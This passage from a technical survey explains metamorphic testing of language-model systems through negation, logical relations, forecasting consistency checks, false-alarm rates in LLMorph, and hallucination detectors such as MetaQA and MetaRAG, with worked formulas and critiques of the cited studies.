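A developer can also use negation to decide how far to trust a model's answer. Lee, An and Yoo (2025) did this in *METAMON* to find code that behaves differently from its documentation. Their tool first records what a piece of Java code does as an automatic test. In their example, a function should, according to its documentation, return the package name from a longer name, so "line.separator" should give "line". A fault makes it return "ine", so the recorded test checks that the result equals "ine".

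The tool asks GPT-3.5 whether this test agrees with the documentation, and asks the same about the inverse test, which asserts that the result does *not* equal "ine". For each test, the model can answer "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable". If the documentation specifies whether the result equals "ine", exactly one of the two tests is correct. If it doesn't, the right answer to both is "undecidable", just as a "neutral" label stays "neutral" under negation in natural language inference.

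The tool asks each question *n* = 5 times. Let $a_i$ be the answers about the original test and $b_i$ the answers about its inverse, with 1 for "correct", 0 for "undecidable" and −1 for "incorrect". The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\right).$$

A score of −1 means the model rejected the original test and accepted the inverse every time, which suggests the code doesn't match its documentation. If the model accepts both, it contradicts itself and the score is 0, so the tool treats a violation as a lack of evidence.

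Lee and colleagues tried this on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of which had a mismatch from a seeded fault. When the tool reported every pair with a negative score, 72% of its reports were right (precision) and it found 48% of the mismatches (recall). Random reports would have had a precision of about 50%. With a stricter threshold of −0.4, precision rose to 93% and recall fell to 20%. Many pairs scored exactly 0, either because the model kept answering "undecidable" or because its answers cancelled out.

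When the score used only the original question, negative scores identified mismatches no better than chance. The rank correlation between the score and the share of mismatches was almost as strong with the inverse question alone (−0.991) as with both questions (−0.992), so the benefit may have come mostly from how the inverse question was worded and less from comparing the two answers. But the correlation shows only that lower scores go with more mismatches, so using the inverse question alone might still identify fewer mismatches than using both.

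Comparing the answers cannot catch a mistake that affects both equally. The tool gave 21 mismatches a score of 0.8 or more, indicating high confidence that the code matched its documentation. Lee and colleagues attributed 16 of these to faulty reasoning by the model. In one, the test involved comparing two fractions, and several of GPT-3.5's answers stated that 1/2 is less than 1/3. A model that makes this error will accept the wrong test and reject its inverse, so its answers are consistent but both wrong.

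### Sentences that differ by one word

Negation also causes trouble for the software that compares texts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MeTMaP*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison. Each test uses three sentences. In one, the base sentence *b* is "I appreciate it, that is good to know." The positive sentence *p*, "It is a pleasure to know that", keeps the meaning but changes the structure. The negative sentence *n* only adds "do not" before "appreciate". If *d* is the distance between two vectors, the relation is

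$$d(b, p) < d(b, n).$$

Wang and colleagues built 40,000 such triplets using eight kinds of change, including swapped words, different numbers and added negations. They tested 203 combinations of an embedding model and a distance measure. The best combination satisfied the relation for 41.51% of the triplets, and 120 satisfied it for less than 20%. Guessing would score 50%, so on these triplets the models consistently placed sentences with similar wording closer together than sentences with similar meanings. When the negative sentence came from another triplet and shared little wording with the base, 177 of the combinations scored above 95%.

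Models that read both sentences together did much better. The best of them, trained on natural language inference, scored 89%.

Some of the triplets are questionable. Human judges checked 800 and found that 86.5% met the requirements for both meaning and structure. One of the eight changes is deleting words, and the "negative" sentence it produces often doesn't contradict the base sentence. For example, if Jordan started all 16 games in 2012, it is also true that Jordan started all 16 games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the positive sentence should still be closer to the base because it keeps everything the base says.

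Whether the relation is valid depends on what the system does with the match. Some products store answers and reuse them for similar questions. If the stored question is "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" with the answer "yes", reusing that answer for "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?" would be dangerous, so the relation is necessary. It may not be valid for document search, because someone who looks up "Coffee causes heart disease" may well want an article that says coffee does not cause heart disease, and a good search system could rank that article above a paraphrase of the query.

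The results also affect how testers should compare free-text answers. LLMorph and similar tools use embeddings, which may place "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" close together. An invariance test would then miss a real fault, and a negation test would report a false alarm because the changed answer would be treated as unchanged. A model trained on natural language inference is probably better for comparing answers that may differ only by a negation.

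### Symmetry, inverses and transitivity

Logical links can involve more than a statement and its negation. Some relationships are symmetrical, like marriage, and others have an inverse, as "parent" has "child". A relationship *R* is transitive if

$$R(a, b) \text{ and } R(b, c) \;\Rightarrow\; R(a, c).$$

"Is an ancestor of" is transitive, whereas "is a parent of" and "is a friend of" are not.

A tester can check these links using only the system's own answers, without knowing the facts. Suppose a system answers "yes" when asked whether Ada is an ancestor of Ben and whether Ben is an ancestor of Carl, but "no" when asked whether Ada is an ancestor of Carl. At least one of the three answers is wrong, but the tester cannot tell which without a family tree. A system that answers "no" to every ancestry question never triggers the test, because the relation constrains the third answer only when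 the first two are "yes".

Some links that seem transitive depend on time. Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which is now the Russian city of Kaliningrad, but he was not born in Russia. The link holds only if both facts refer to the same date.

LLMorph tests symmetry and inverses by asking a model how two people or things in a text are related, then asking again with the two swapped. The answer should stay the same for symmetrical relationships, where the failure rate was 6%, and become the opposite for asymmetrical ones, where it was 80%. Cho and colleagues list the second metamorphic relation among the most effective in their study, but they also give a reason to doubt the 80% figure, which is that a pair can have several correct descriptions. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model could correctly answer "son" for one order and "predecessor" for the other,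 but fail the test because the expected answer was "father". Asking for a label from a fixed list would avoid this.

More complicated links need more conditions. In the catalogue's summary of one relation, if *a* has an asymmetrical relationship to *b* and a symmetrical one to *c*, then *c* should have the same relationship to *b* as *a* does. This holds if *a* is the child of *b* and the full sibling of *c*, because *c* is then also the child of *b*, but it fails if *a* is the parent of *b* and the sibling of *c*, because *c* is then the aunt or uncle of *b*.

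Four of LLMorph's relations concern entailment, and the models violated them in at most 2% of test groups. In one, a first text entails a second, which entails a third, and the system must not say that the first contradicts the third. The requirement could be stricter, since the first text must then *entail* the third. A system that always answered "neutral" would be wrong but still pass. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the models can follow a chain of entailments.

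### Joining and splitting statements

"A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true. If a fact-checking system labels two statements true, it should label their conjunction true, and if it labels either one false, it should label the conjunction false. For fake news detection, Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes the second half of this rule and its converse, that if a false text is split into parts, at least one part should be false.

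The splitting relation does not hold when only the connection between the parts is false. "The mayor resigned because of the scandal" may be false even though the mayor did resign and there was a scandal. The tester has to restrict the input relation to texts whose parts together contain every claim in the whole text.

Joining has a less obvious exception, which arises when the specification tells a system to answer "yes" if something is more likely than not. If two independent events each have a probability of 60%, the correct answer is "yes" for each. The probability that both happen is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the correct answer for the conjunction is "no", and a test that requires "yes" would report a false alarm. The converse always holds, because if both events together are more likely than not, each must be too. Where the facts are uncertain, asking for probabilities is better, since their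 relations do not have this problem.

### Generating questions from known facts

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, used logical links to create questions on a large scale. They wanted to find factual hallucinations, which are fluent statements that contradict known facts. Their tool works as follows:

1. It collects facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relationship and an object, for example "Haruki Murakami, influenced by, Richard Brautigan". Li's group gathered about 1.6 million facts about 54,483 people, places and other subjects.
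2. It derives new facts using five kinds of rule: negation, symmetry, inverse, transitivity and combinations of these. From the example, the inverse rule derives that Brautigan influenced Murakami. A combined rule can derive that two people took part in the same war.
3. It turns each derived fact into a question with the expected answer "yes", or into a question about the opposite with the expected answer "no".
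4. It asks the model for an answer and for the facts and reasoning behind it.
5. It breaks the reasoning into facts of the same three-part form and compares them with the facts from the database.

The last step can find mistakes that checking the answer alone would miss. One question was whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same conflict. Both served in the First World War, so the correct answer is "yes". Llama 2 7B's answer was "yes", but its output included the false claim that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars.

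The tool scores the overlap between the two sets of facts, with one score for the relationships and another for the people or things they connect. It reports a hallucination if either score is below 0.8. A correct answer supported by other true facts could fall below that threshold, so this step can also produce false alarms.

Li's group tested six models from 2023 with 7,200 questions. The rate of reported hallucinations ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model, and questions from the transitivity rule produced the most hallucinations. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning, which suggests that the models often failed to combine facts they had learned. The tool counts "I don't know" as a correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have a hallucination rate of zero.

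Drowzee uses an oracle, which metamorphic testing normally avoids. Each test asks one question and compares the model's answer with a known or derived fact, which serves as the reference answer. The logical rules connect facts in the database rather than answers from the model. A metamorphic relation has to link the outputs for at least two inputs, so this comparison is not one, although Li and colleagues describe it as metamorphic testing and the survey by Zheng and colleagues includes it. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of the tool that adds reasoning about time and still pairs every question with a reference answer.

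A tester could turn the same rules into a metamorphic test by asking the model about the original facts as well as the derived one and comparing its answers. MetaQA, another tool for finding hallucinations, is closer to this approach because it checks synonym and antonym versions of a model's own answer. The two designs find different faults. If a model answers that Kyoto is in China, it will also answer that a temple in Kyoto is in China. Those answers are consistent, so only the reference answer reveals the mistake. The metamorphic version needs no database, so it also works for a company's private documents or for events too recent to be in Wikidata.

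Errors or gaps in the database can make a reference answer wrong. The logic program that Drowzee uses answers "no" to anything it cannot derive. If Wikidata omits one of an author's prizes, the program may conclude that two authors have no prize in common when they do.

The wording of some question pairs also allows correct answers that aren't opposites. One pair requires opposite answers to whether two diseases have "similar" symptoms and whether they have "totally different" symptoms. A doctor could answer "no" to both if the diseases share one minor symptom. In another template, a claim that something "is impossible" is followed by "Am I right?" An event that never happened may still have been possible, so the correct answer need not be the opposite of the answer to the plain question. "Am I right?" also presents the claim as the user's opinion, so a wrong answer could be due to sycophancy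 instead of missing knowledge.

### Probabilities that have to agree

Forecasting is an extreme case of the oracle problem, because nobody knows the correct answer until the event has happened or failed to happen. But the probabilities that a system gives to related events must still agree with each other. For any events *A* and *B*,

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A).$$

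Suppose a system gives a 35% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March and a 40% chance that it will make that cut and unemployment will rise. Whenever the second event happens, the first happens too, so the first cannot be less likely. The tester can therefore tell before March that at least one forecast is wrong.

The probability of a conjunction also has a lower limit:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \geq P(A) + P(B) - 1.$$

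If *A* has a probability of 80% and *B* has a probability of 70%, then *A* has a 20% chance of not happening and *B* has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one of them doesn't happen is at most the sum of these, 50%, so the probability that both happen is at least 50%.

These relations follow from the rules of probability, so they apply to every correct forecaster. The difficulty is again in the input relation. "Will the bank cut rates by the end of March?" and "Will the bank leave rates unchanged until the end of April?" are not exact opposites, because the deadlines differ. Contraries need an inequality here too. A system can consistently give two election candidates a 45% chance of winning each, because a third candidate may account for the remaining 10%, but it cannot consistently give them 60% each, because the total exceeds 100%.

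In 2023 Fluri and colleagues proposed testing forecasters in this way and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers even on simple checks such as negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten checks. One concerns conditional probabilities, where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* if *A* happens:

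$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

GPT-4o wrote the negated and combined questions, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the required logical form. The researchers also chose pairs of related questions. A question that combines SpaceX's value with Sri Lanka's rice harvest would be logically acceptable but unlike anything a forecaster normally answers.

### Measuring how badly forecasts conflict

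A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 51% is inconsistent, but too slightly to matter much. Paleka and colleagues therefore measured each conflict by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a system trades bets that pay $1 if a candidate wins, at a price equal to the probability it gives. If it prices bets on two rival candidates at 60 cents each, a trader can sell it both for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. This guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents is called arbitrage.

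The measure uses a different kind of market, in which a trader moves the price of each event from the system's probability *F* to a new value *p*. The trader gains log(*p*/*F*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *F*)) if it doesn't, and either gain can be negative. The measure is the largest total gain the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome, which is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

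For negation, let the system give probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to *p* and 1 − *p*, so that they add up to 1. The total gain is

$$\log\frac{p}{a} + \log\frac{p}{1-b} \quad \text{if the event happens, and} \quad \log\frac{1-p}{1-a} + \log\frac{1-p}{b} \quad \text{if it does not.}$$

Raising *p* increases the first total and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. Solving for *p* and substituting it gives

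$$V(a, b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

In one example from the study, a system gives Trump a 50% chance of being elected and someone else a 70% chance. If somebody is certain to be elected, the trader's best choice is to move the prices to about 39.6% and 60.4%. The trader then gains about 0.043 whether Trump wins (−0.234 + 0.277) or loses (0.190 − 0.147).

Paleka and colleagues count a conflict as a violation if the measure is at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving a probability of 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. With 50% and 51%, the measure is only about 0.0001. Conflicts below the threshold could be due to normal variation between runs.

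The measure also penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite add up to 10 points more than 100%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 10 points less. But the second pair has a score of about 0.057, over five times as high as the first, because the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% given for the opposite.

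Because the unit is always profit, the tester can also add up results from different checks. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate measure for each check, which made such totals hard to interpret.

### Consistency and accuracy

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the conjunction check, because 0.5 is not more than 0.5. It passes seven of the ten checks in total. One of the three it fails is the check for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

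To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions about events between May and August 2024 that had since been settled. Of these, 242 came from forecasting websites, and the researchers took another 1,000 from a set generated from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

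where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

The forecasters were eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with different prompts. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the link varied greatly between checks. For some checks, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9. Others provided little information about accuracy, possibly because a forecaster can pass them by staying close to 50%.

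These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they do not show which of one forecaster's answers to trust. The sample was also small, and several forecasters were versions of the same model. The correlations may exist because stronger models are better at both forecasting and logic.

Another experiment in the study supports this interpretation. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and uses the same arbitrage calculation to adjust the answers until they agree. This improved its results on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and did not make its forecasts more accurate. A developer who optimises a system for a consistency check can therefore no longer rely on that check as a sign of accuracy.

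The events in the accuracy tests happened within a few months. To cover longer periods, the researchers published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will be settled by 2028. Testers can run these checks now, but they can't find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate until the questions are settled.

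## How many violations are real faults, and how many faults are missed

Zheng and colleagues define a violation as a sign of a fault. This is correct for an exact mathematical relation, but not always for language. Cho and colleagues describe a language relation as more of a guideline that testers can implement in many ways, and the programs that change the text and compare the answers make mistakes.

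A tester needs to know what share of violations are real faults and what share of real faults cause a violation. The study by Cho and colleagues provides the most extensive evidence on both.

### Failure rates in 560,000 test groups

Cho and colleagues chose 36 of the 191 relations they had collected, some suited to many tasks and others to only one. They used LLMorph to run these relations on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2. The four tasks were question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction, in which the model names the relationship between two people or things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs at random from a public dataset. The runs produced 561,267 test groups.

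The models violated the relations in 18% of test groups on average. The failure rate of individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with a median of 15%.

| Change to the input | Required answer | Tasks | Test groups | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | Same | Question answering, relation extraction | 5,178 | 14% |
| Append a random sentence | Same | All except sentiment | 14,217 | 11% |
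| Add a negation | Different | All four | 19,997 | 27% |
| Swap two people or things in an asymmetrical relationship | Opposite | Relation extraction | 2,165 | 80% |

These rates depend partly on the task. Relation extraction had an average failure rate of 32%, compared with 25% for sentiment analysis, 17% for natural language inference and 12% for question answering, so a relation that applies only to relation extraction will tend to look more effective than it is. The models differed less, with rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. The rate for an appended sentence is barely above the 10% the study found when the input was unchanged. These two rates cover slightly different tasks, but most of the failures after an appended sentence could be due to random variation.

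The models might do worse on a company's own texts, because they had probably seen the public datasets during training. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered suspiciously well when the follow-up input was badly garbled.

### Checking violations by hand

Cho and colleagues read a random sample of violations, three for each combination of model, task and relation. Three of the researchers divided up the sample and compared the inputs and outputs. They judged 62% of the sampled violations to be real faults and the other 38% to be false alarms.

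The study gives its sample size as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results, while Terragni uses 937. Three violations for each of the 324 combinations would make 972, but some relations had hardly any violations, which could explain either figure. The difference is too small to matter for the 62%. Apparently only one person judged each violation, which is a more important limitation because the result doesn't show how often two careful readers would disagree.

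Most false alarms came from the change to the input. Some changes were too large, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others were too small for a relation that required a different answer.

Many of the other false alarms were caused by the program that compared the answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the program did not match "unknown" with a similar reply. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the model gave two different but correct names for a relationship, such as "son" and "successor". Natural language inference had no false alarms of this kind, because the program only had to compare three fixed labels.

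The researchers blamed the relation for only one violation. That number is probably too low, because the categories overlap. If a tester negates a hypothesis and the correct label is still "neutral", a reader can blame either the change for being too small or the relation for requiring a different label.

Cho and colleagues report in their paper on LLMorph that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. On several tasks, a high share of the violations found by inserting words or changing capitalization were real faults. Testers will waste less time on false alarms if they start with relations like these and with tasks that have fixed labels.

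Cho and colleagues collected false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of language software and found them comparable with their own rate of 38%. Terragni concludes that language models do not make the problem worse. The earlier rates ranged from 0% to 57%, but in 11 of the 15 studies even the highest rate was below 38%. Each study used its own relations and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

The product of 18% and 62%, about 11%, is not a valid estimate of the share of test groups that revealed a real fault, because the sample contained about the same number of violations from every combination, however many it had. Suppose a tester runs two relations on 1,000 test groups each. Relation A has 20 violations, of which 90% are real, and relation B has 800, of which 30% are real. Multiplying the average failure rate (41%) by the average share of real faults (60%) gives about 25%, but the tester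 actually found 18 + 240 = 258 real faults in 2,000 test groups, or 13%.

To estimate the rate correctly, the tester has to multiply within each combination *c* before averaging:

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c \lambda_c p_c}{\sum_c n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of test groups, $\lambda_c$ the failure rate and $p_c$ the share of violations that are real. Cho and colleagues have published their data, so someone could do this calculation for their study. With only three violations per combination, each $p_c$ would be very rough.

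### Comparing relations with labels

The datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to each source input was right. They report these approximate shares of all test groups, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in 37% of test groups (27% + 10%), and the relation was satisfied in 73% of those (27 ÷ 37). Cho and colleagues explain that a wrong answer to the source input often comes with a similar wrong answer to the follow-up. A relation that requires the two answers to match cannot detect this.

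These percentages are less exact than they look, because they imply that 21% of test groups violated their relation, while the study reports 18% elsewhere. For some relations the gap is much larger. When LLMorph swapped the people or things in a symmetrical relationship, the study reports a failure rate of 6% but counts 49% of the test groups as violations in its comparison with labels. It does not explain the difference.

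The results for each task show where the wrong answers were:

| Task | Source answer wrong | Share of these where the relation was satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 88% |
| Natural language inference | 29% | 79% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 72% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 66% |

The 87% error rate on relation extraction is probably too high. That dataset lists several correct relationships for a text, and Cho and colleagues chose one at random as the label, so a model that named another correct one was counted as wrong. Excluding this task, the source answer was wrong in about 24% of test groups, and the metamorphic relations missed about 80% of those errors.

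These figures are for one relation at a time. Running many relations on the same text gives more chances to catch a wrong answer, so a smaller share of wrong answers would pass them all.

In 11% of test groups, the relation was violated although the source answer was right. Cho and colleagues present these groups as faults that labelled testing missed, but some must be false alarms, since a group contains a fault only if the follow-up answer was wrong. If a model answers "Santiago" when asked for the capital of Chile and "unknown" when asked for the "apitpul", the test group belongs to this 11%, although few people would blame the model. In another 10%, the relation was violated and the source answer was wrong, so the model made at least one mistake even if the group was flagged for a bad reason.

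The comparison also puts labels at a disadvantage, because it uses them only for the source input. If an invariance relation is valid and the change worked, the follow-up input has the same correct answer, so the tester can check both outputs against the same label. If the outputs differ, at least one must differ from the label, so exact labels would reveal every real fault that an invariance relation finds, as well as the errors that the model repeats. The 11% therefore shows the benefit of testing more inputs, whereas the advantage of relations over labels is that they work when no labels are available.

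Cho and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using relations to choose which inputs people label. This directs expensive human labelling to inputs where the model has probably made a mistake. But a team that labels only the violations will miss the 27% of test groups where a wrong answer satisfied the relation. Labelling a random sample of the groups that passed would let the team estimate how many faults it is missing.

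### Running the failures again

Since a model may answer differently each time, Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed test groups nine times with the same inputs. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% failed only in the first. On average, a repeat run reproduced the violation about 61% of the time. The researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern.

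However, a violation that recurs every time is no more likely to be a real fault. In the sample that the researchers had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. (Both are below 28%, probably because the sample gave extra weight to relations with few violations.) Among false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% failed every time, because a garbled question stays garbled on every run. False alarms caused by the comparison of answers were much less stable, and at most 11% of any type failed every time, because a small difference in wording can bring two answers above the similarity threshold. Keeping only the violations that recurred every time would remove most of the false alarms caused by comparison, but also about four in five real faults.

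Running only the failures again also leaves out the test groups that passed by luck. Suppose 1,000 test groups each have a 10% chance of failing. About 100 fail the first time, and the tester runs those again. If the tester had run all 1,000 groups ten times, the share that failed at least once would have been

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%,$$

or about 650 groups, so the tester never learns of about 550 of them. The groups that fail the first time are also not typical. A group that fails 90% of the time is nine times as likely to be among them as one that fails 10% of the time. The 28% therefore describes the violations that the study happened to find, and doesn't show how stable the models are in general.

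Because false alarms tend to recur from run to run, it is easier to use metamorphic relations to detect changes in a system. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations, running them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watching for a shift in the failure rate. If the team saves its follow-up inputs, the same badly changed texts will cause roughly the same number of false alarms each time, so a sudden rise in the failure rate probably reflects a real change in the system. A fall is harder to interpret, because the new version may be making fewer mistakes or making the same mistakes more consistently.

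### Newer models and changing documents

Cho and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. The closest comparison with newer models is *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026), which tested a different kind of system. These systems search a collection of documents and pass the best-matching passage to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer. The researchers kept each question the same and changed the documents, the retrieved passage or the search settings. Some changes added irrelevant sentences, computer code or typing errors, and others divided the documents at different points. The researchers ran 28,500 tests, using 300 questions from each of five datasets and up to 11 kinds of change.

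The average failure rate was between 4.9% and 10.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after the search. Off-topic sentences caused violations in 1.0% to 11.4% of tests. The highest rates, from 11.5% to 27.6%, came from adding a statement that contradicted the correct answer. The relation then usually required the system to change its answer or mention the conflict. This requirement is debatable if the original statement is still there, because a system could have good reason to trust the original more.

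These rates are lower than the 18% in the study by Cho and colleagues, but they don't show that models have improved. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly in ten out of ten trials with the documents and wrongly without them. This was a sensible way to make sure the answers came from the documents, but it also removed the questions on which the system was unstable or consistently wrong.

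The same selection affects the study's most striking result. Kim and colleagues compared the relations' verdicts with the known answers and found F1 scores between 0.927 and 1.000, while the best score from RAGAS, a common set of automatic measures for such systems, was 0.570. But because every source answer was already known to be correct, comparing the new answer with the source answer was the same as comparing it with the reference answer whenever the change should not affect the answer. On the four financial datasets the program compared numbers, so mistakes were unlikely. The scores show that the automatic comparison is accurate, but a company that doesn't know which of its source answers are correct shouldn't expect to find 93% of its faults.

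The faults were also not easy to repair. Kim and colleagues tried retrieving more text, using another model to choose the best passages, and replacing GPT-5-mini with the stronger GPT-5.4. Together these measures corrected 43.1% of the faults they were applied to.

### False beliefs that a model repeats

Many people wrongly believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. If a model has learned this from its training data, it may give the same wrong answer however the tester words the question. If it does, its answers satisfy every invariance relation, and adding more paraphrases doesn't reveal the fault.

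Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also miss faults. SelfCheckGPT looks for disagreement between several responses to one prompt, assuming that a model's invented answers vary more than its true ones. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) points out that this can fail when a model is so confident that it repeats the same wrong answer.

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, tried to detect such errors with a tool called MetaQA. It works in four steps:

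1. It asks the model a question and requests a short factual answer.
2. It asks the same model to write several rewordings of the answer and several negations of it.
3. It asks the model about each of these statements separately, and the model answers "yes" (it is true), "no" or "not sure".
4. It scores the replies. If the original answer is right, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the negations.

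With *N* rewordings and *M* negations, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N + M}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\right),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model rejects rewording *i* and 0 if it accepts it, $a_j$ is 1 if the model accepts negation *j* and 0 if it rejects it, and "not sure" always counts as 0.5. The tool reports a hallucination if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose the model rejects two of five rewordings, accepts two of five negations and is unsure about another. The score is then (2 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45, and the tool accepts the answer.

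In one test, a model answered that humans use about 10% of their brains. SelfCheckGPT gave this a score of 0.2 because the repeated answers were similar, but MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the model rejected rewordings of its own claim. This suggests that the model produced the myth when asked an open question but labelled it false when asked to judge it. Asking whether the original answer was true might therefore have caught the mistake too.

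The same example shows how a faulty negation distorts the score. One "negation", "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", restates the original claim. The model correctly rejected it, but the scoring rule counted the rejection in favour of the 10% answer. If the 10% answer had been true, the model would have accepted the restatement, and the rule would have counted that against the answer.

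Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They first had to update the reference answers for 238 of the 817 questions in one dataset, because correct answers were missing or out of date and could also have caused false alarms. With GPT-4o, MetaQA's average precision was 0.699 and its recall 0.504, compared with 0.625 and 0.306 for SelfCheckGPT. MetaQA also had the higher average F1 score on each of the other models, although its score on the open model Mistral 7B was only 0.435. Checking an answer used about 15 times as many tokens as producing it, slightly fewer than SelfCheckGPT needed.

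MetaQA missed about half of GPT-4o's hallucinations, and about three in ten of its warnings were wrong. It can find a false belief only if the model contradicts itself when asked about it in another form. A model that accepts every version of the 10% claim and rejects every real negation gets a score of zero, the same as for a correct answer.

### Checking claims against documents

To catch an error that the model makes consistently, the tester needs information from outside the model. Sok and colleagues' tool, MetaRAG, takes this information from the documents that a system retrieves. Like MetaQA, it divides the system's answer into single claims and writes rewordings and negations of each. It then uses a language model to check whether the retrieved text supports each version, whereas MetaQA checks whether each version is true.

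In one illustration, a user asks whether pregnant women can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the system answers that it is safe throughout pregnancy. The retrieved text advises against taking it in the last three months. The claim gets a high score because the text contradicts it, even if the model would repeat the claim consistently.

MetaRAG uses the same scoring rule as MetaQA for each claim and gives the whole answer the score of its worst claim:

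$$H = \max_i S_i.$$

With an average, one dangerous mistake among nine correct claims would barely raise the score.

The rule works less well when the documents don't mention a claim. The correct verdict is then "not sure" for every rewording and every negation, so the claim scores exactly 0.5, which is also the default threshold. Sok and colleagues write in one place that the tool flags an answer whose score exceeds the threshold, and in another that it also flags one whose score equals it. An invented claim would pass under the first version and fail under the second. Since models often invent details that their sources don't mention, a developer should set the threshold slightly below 0.5.

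Sok and colleagues tried 26 configurations of the tool on 67 answers about a company's internal documents, 31 of which contained hallucinations. They repeated the four best configurations five times and got average F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.940. These scores are much higher than MetaQA's, but they come from a small private dataset and an easier task, since the verifier is given the relevant text. The researchers also selected the best configurations using the same 67 answers they scored them on. They had added or removed unsupported details in some answers to balance the number of good and bad ones, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

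None of the 26 configurations checked the original claims without rewordings or negations, so the experiment can't show how much these metamorphic changes contributed. *MetaRAG* describes the tool as needing no reference answers, but the tool uses the retrieved text as an oracle by treating it as the truth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes another tool that splits answers into claims and checks them against the retrieved text.

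This kind of check finds only errors that the documents can correct. If the system retrieves an old article that repeats the myth about the brain, the article will support the model's false answer, and MetaRAG will give that answer a low hallucination score.

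## How much of a specification a set of relations can test

A model that gives the same false answer to every wording of a question satisfies the relations that link those wordings, as does a model that answers correctly. To describe which systems a set of relations can distinguish, let *S* be the set of systems that the specification permits and *C* the set of systems that satisfy every relation on every input. For a task such as summarising contracts, *S* has many members.

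If all the relations are valid, every permitted system satisfies them, so

$$S \subseteq C.$$

A system in *C* but outside *S* is faulty, and no test built from these relations can expose it. A system in *S* but outside *C* is correct but violates at least one relation, which must then be invalid. For example, a ten-point scorer that rates "excellent" above "good" is in *S* but outside *C* if the tester requires the two scores to match, and its violations are false alarms. (Bad follow-up inputs and faulty comparisons cause further false alarms, which these sets leave out.)

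Nobody can run a relation on every input. Let *P* be the set of systems that pass the tests actually run. With valid relations,

$$S \subseteq C \subseteq P.$$

Running more source inputs brings *P* closer to *C*, but only a new relation can make *C* smaller. A million test groups can therefore leave most of a specification untested if they all use the same few relations.

### Wrong functions that pass every test for the sine

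For a sine program, *S* contains only one function, sin *x*. Suppose the tester uses three valid relations:

$$f(\pi - x) = f(x), \qquad f(-x) = -f(x), \qquad f(3x) = 3f(x) - 4f(x)^3.$$

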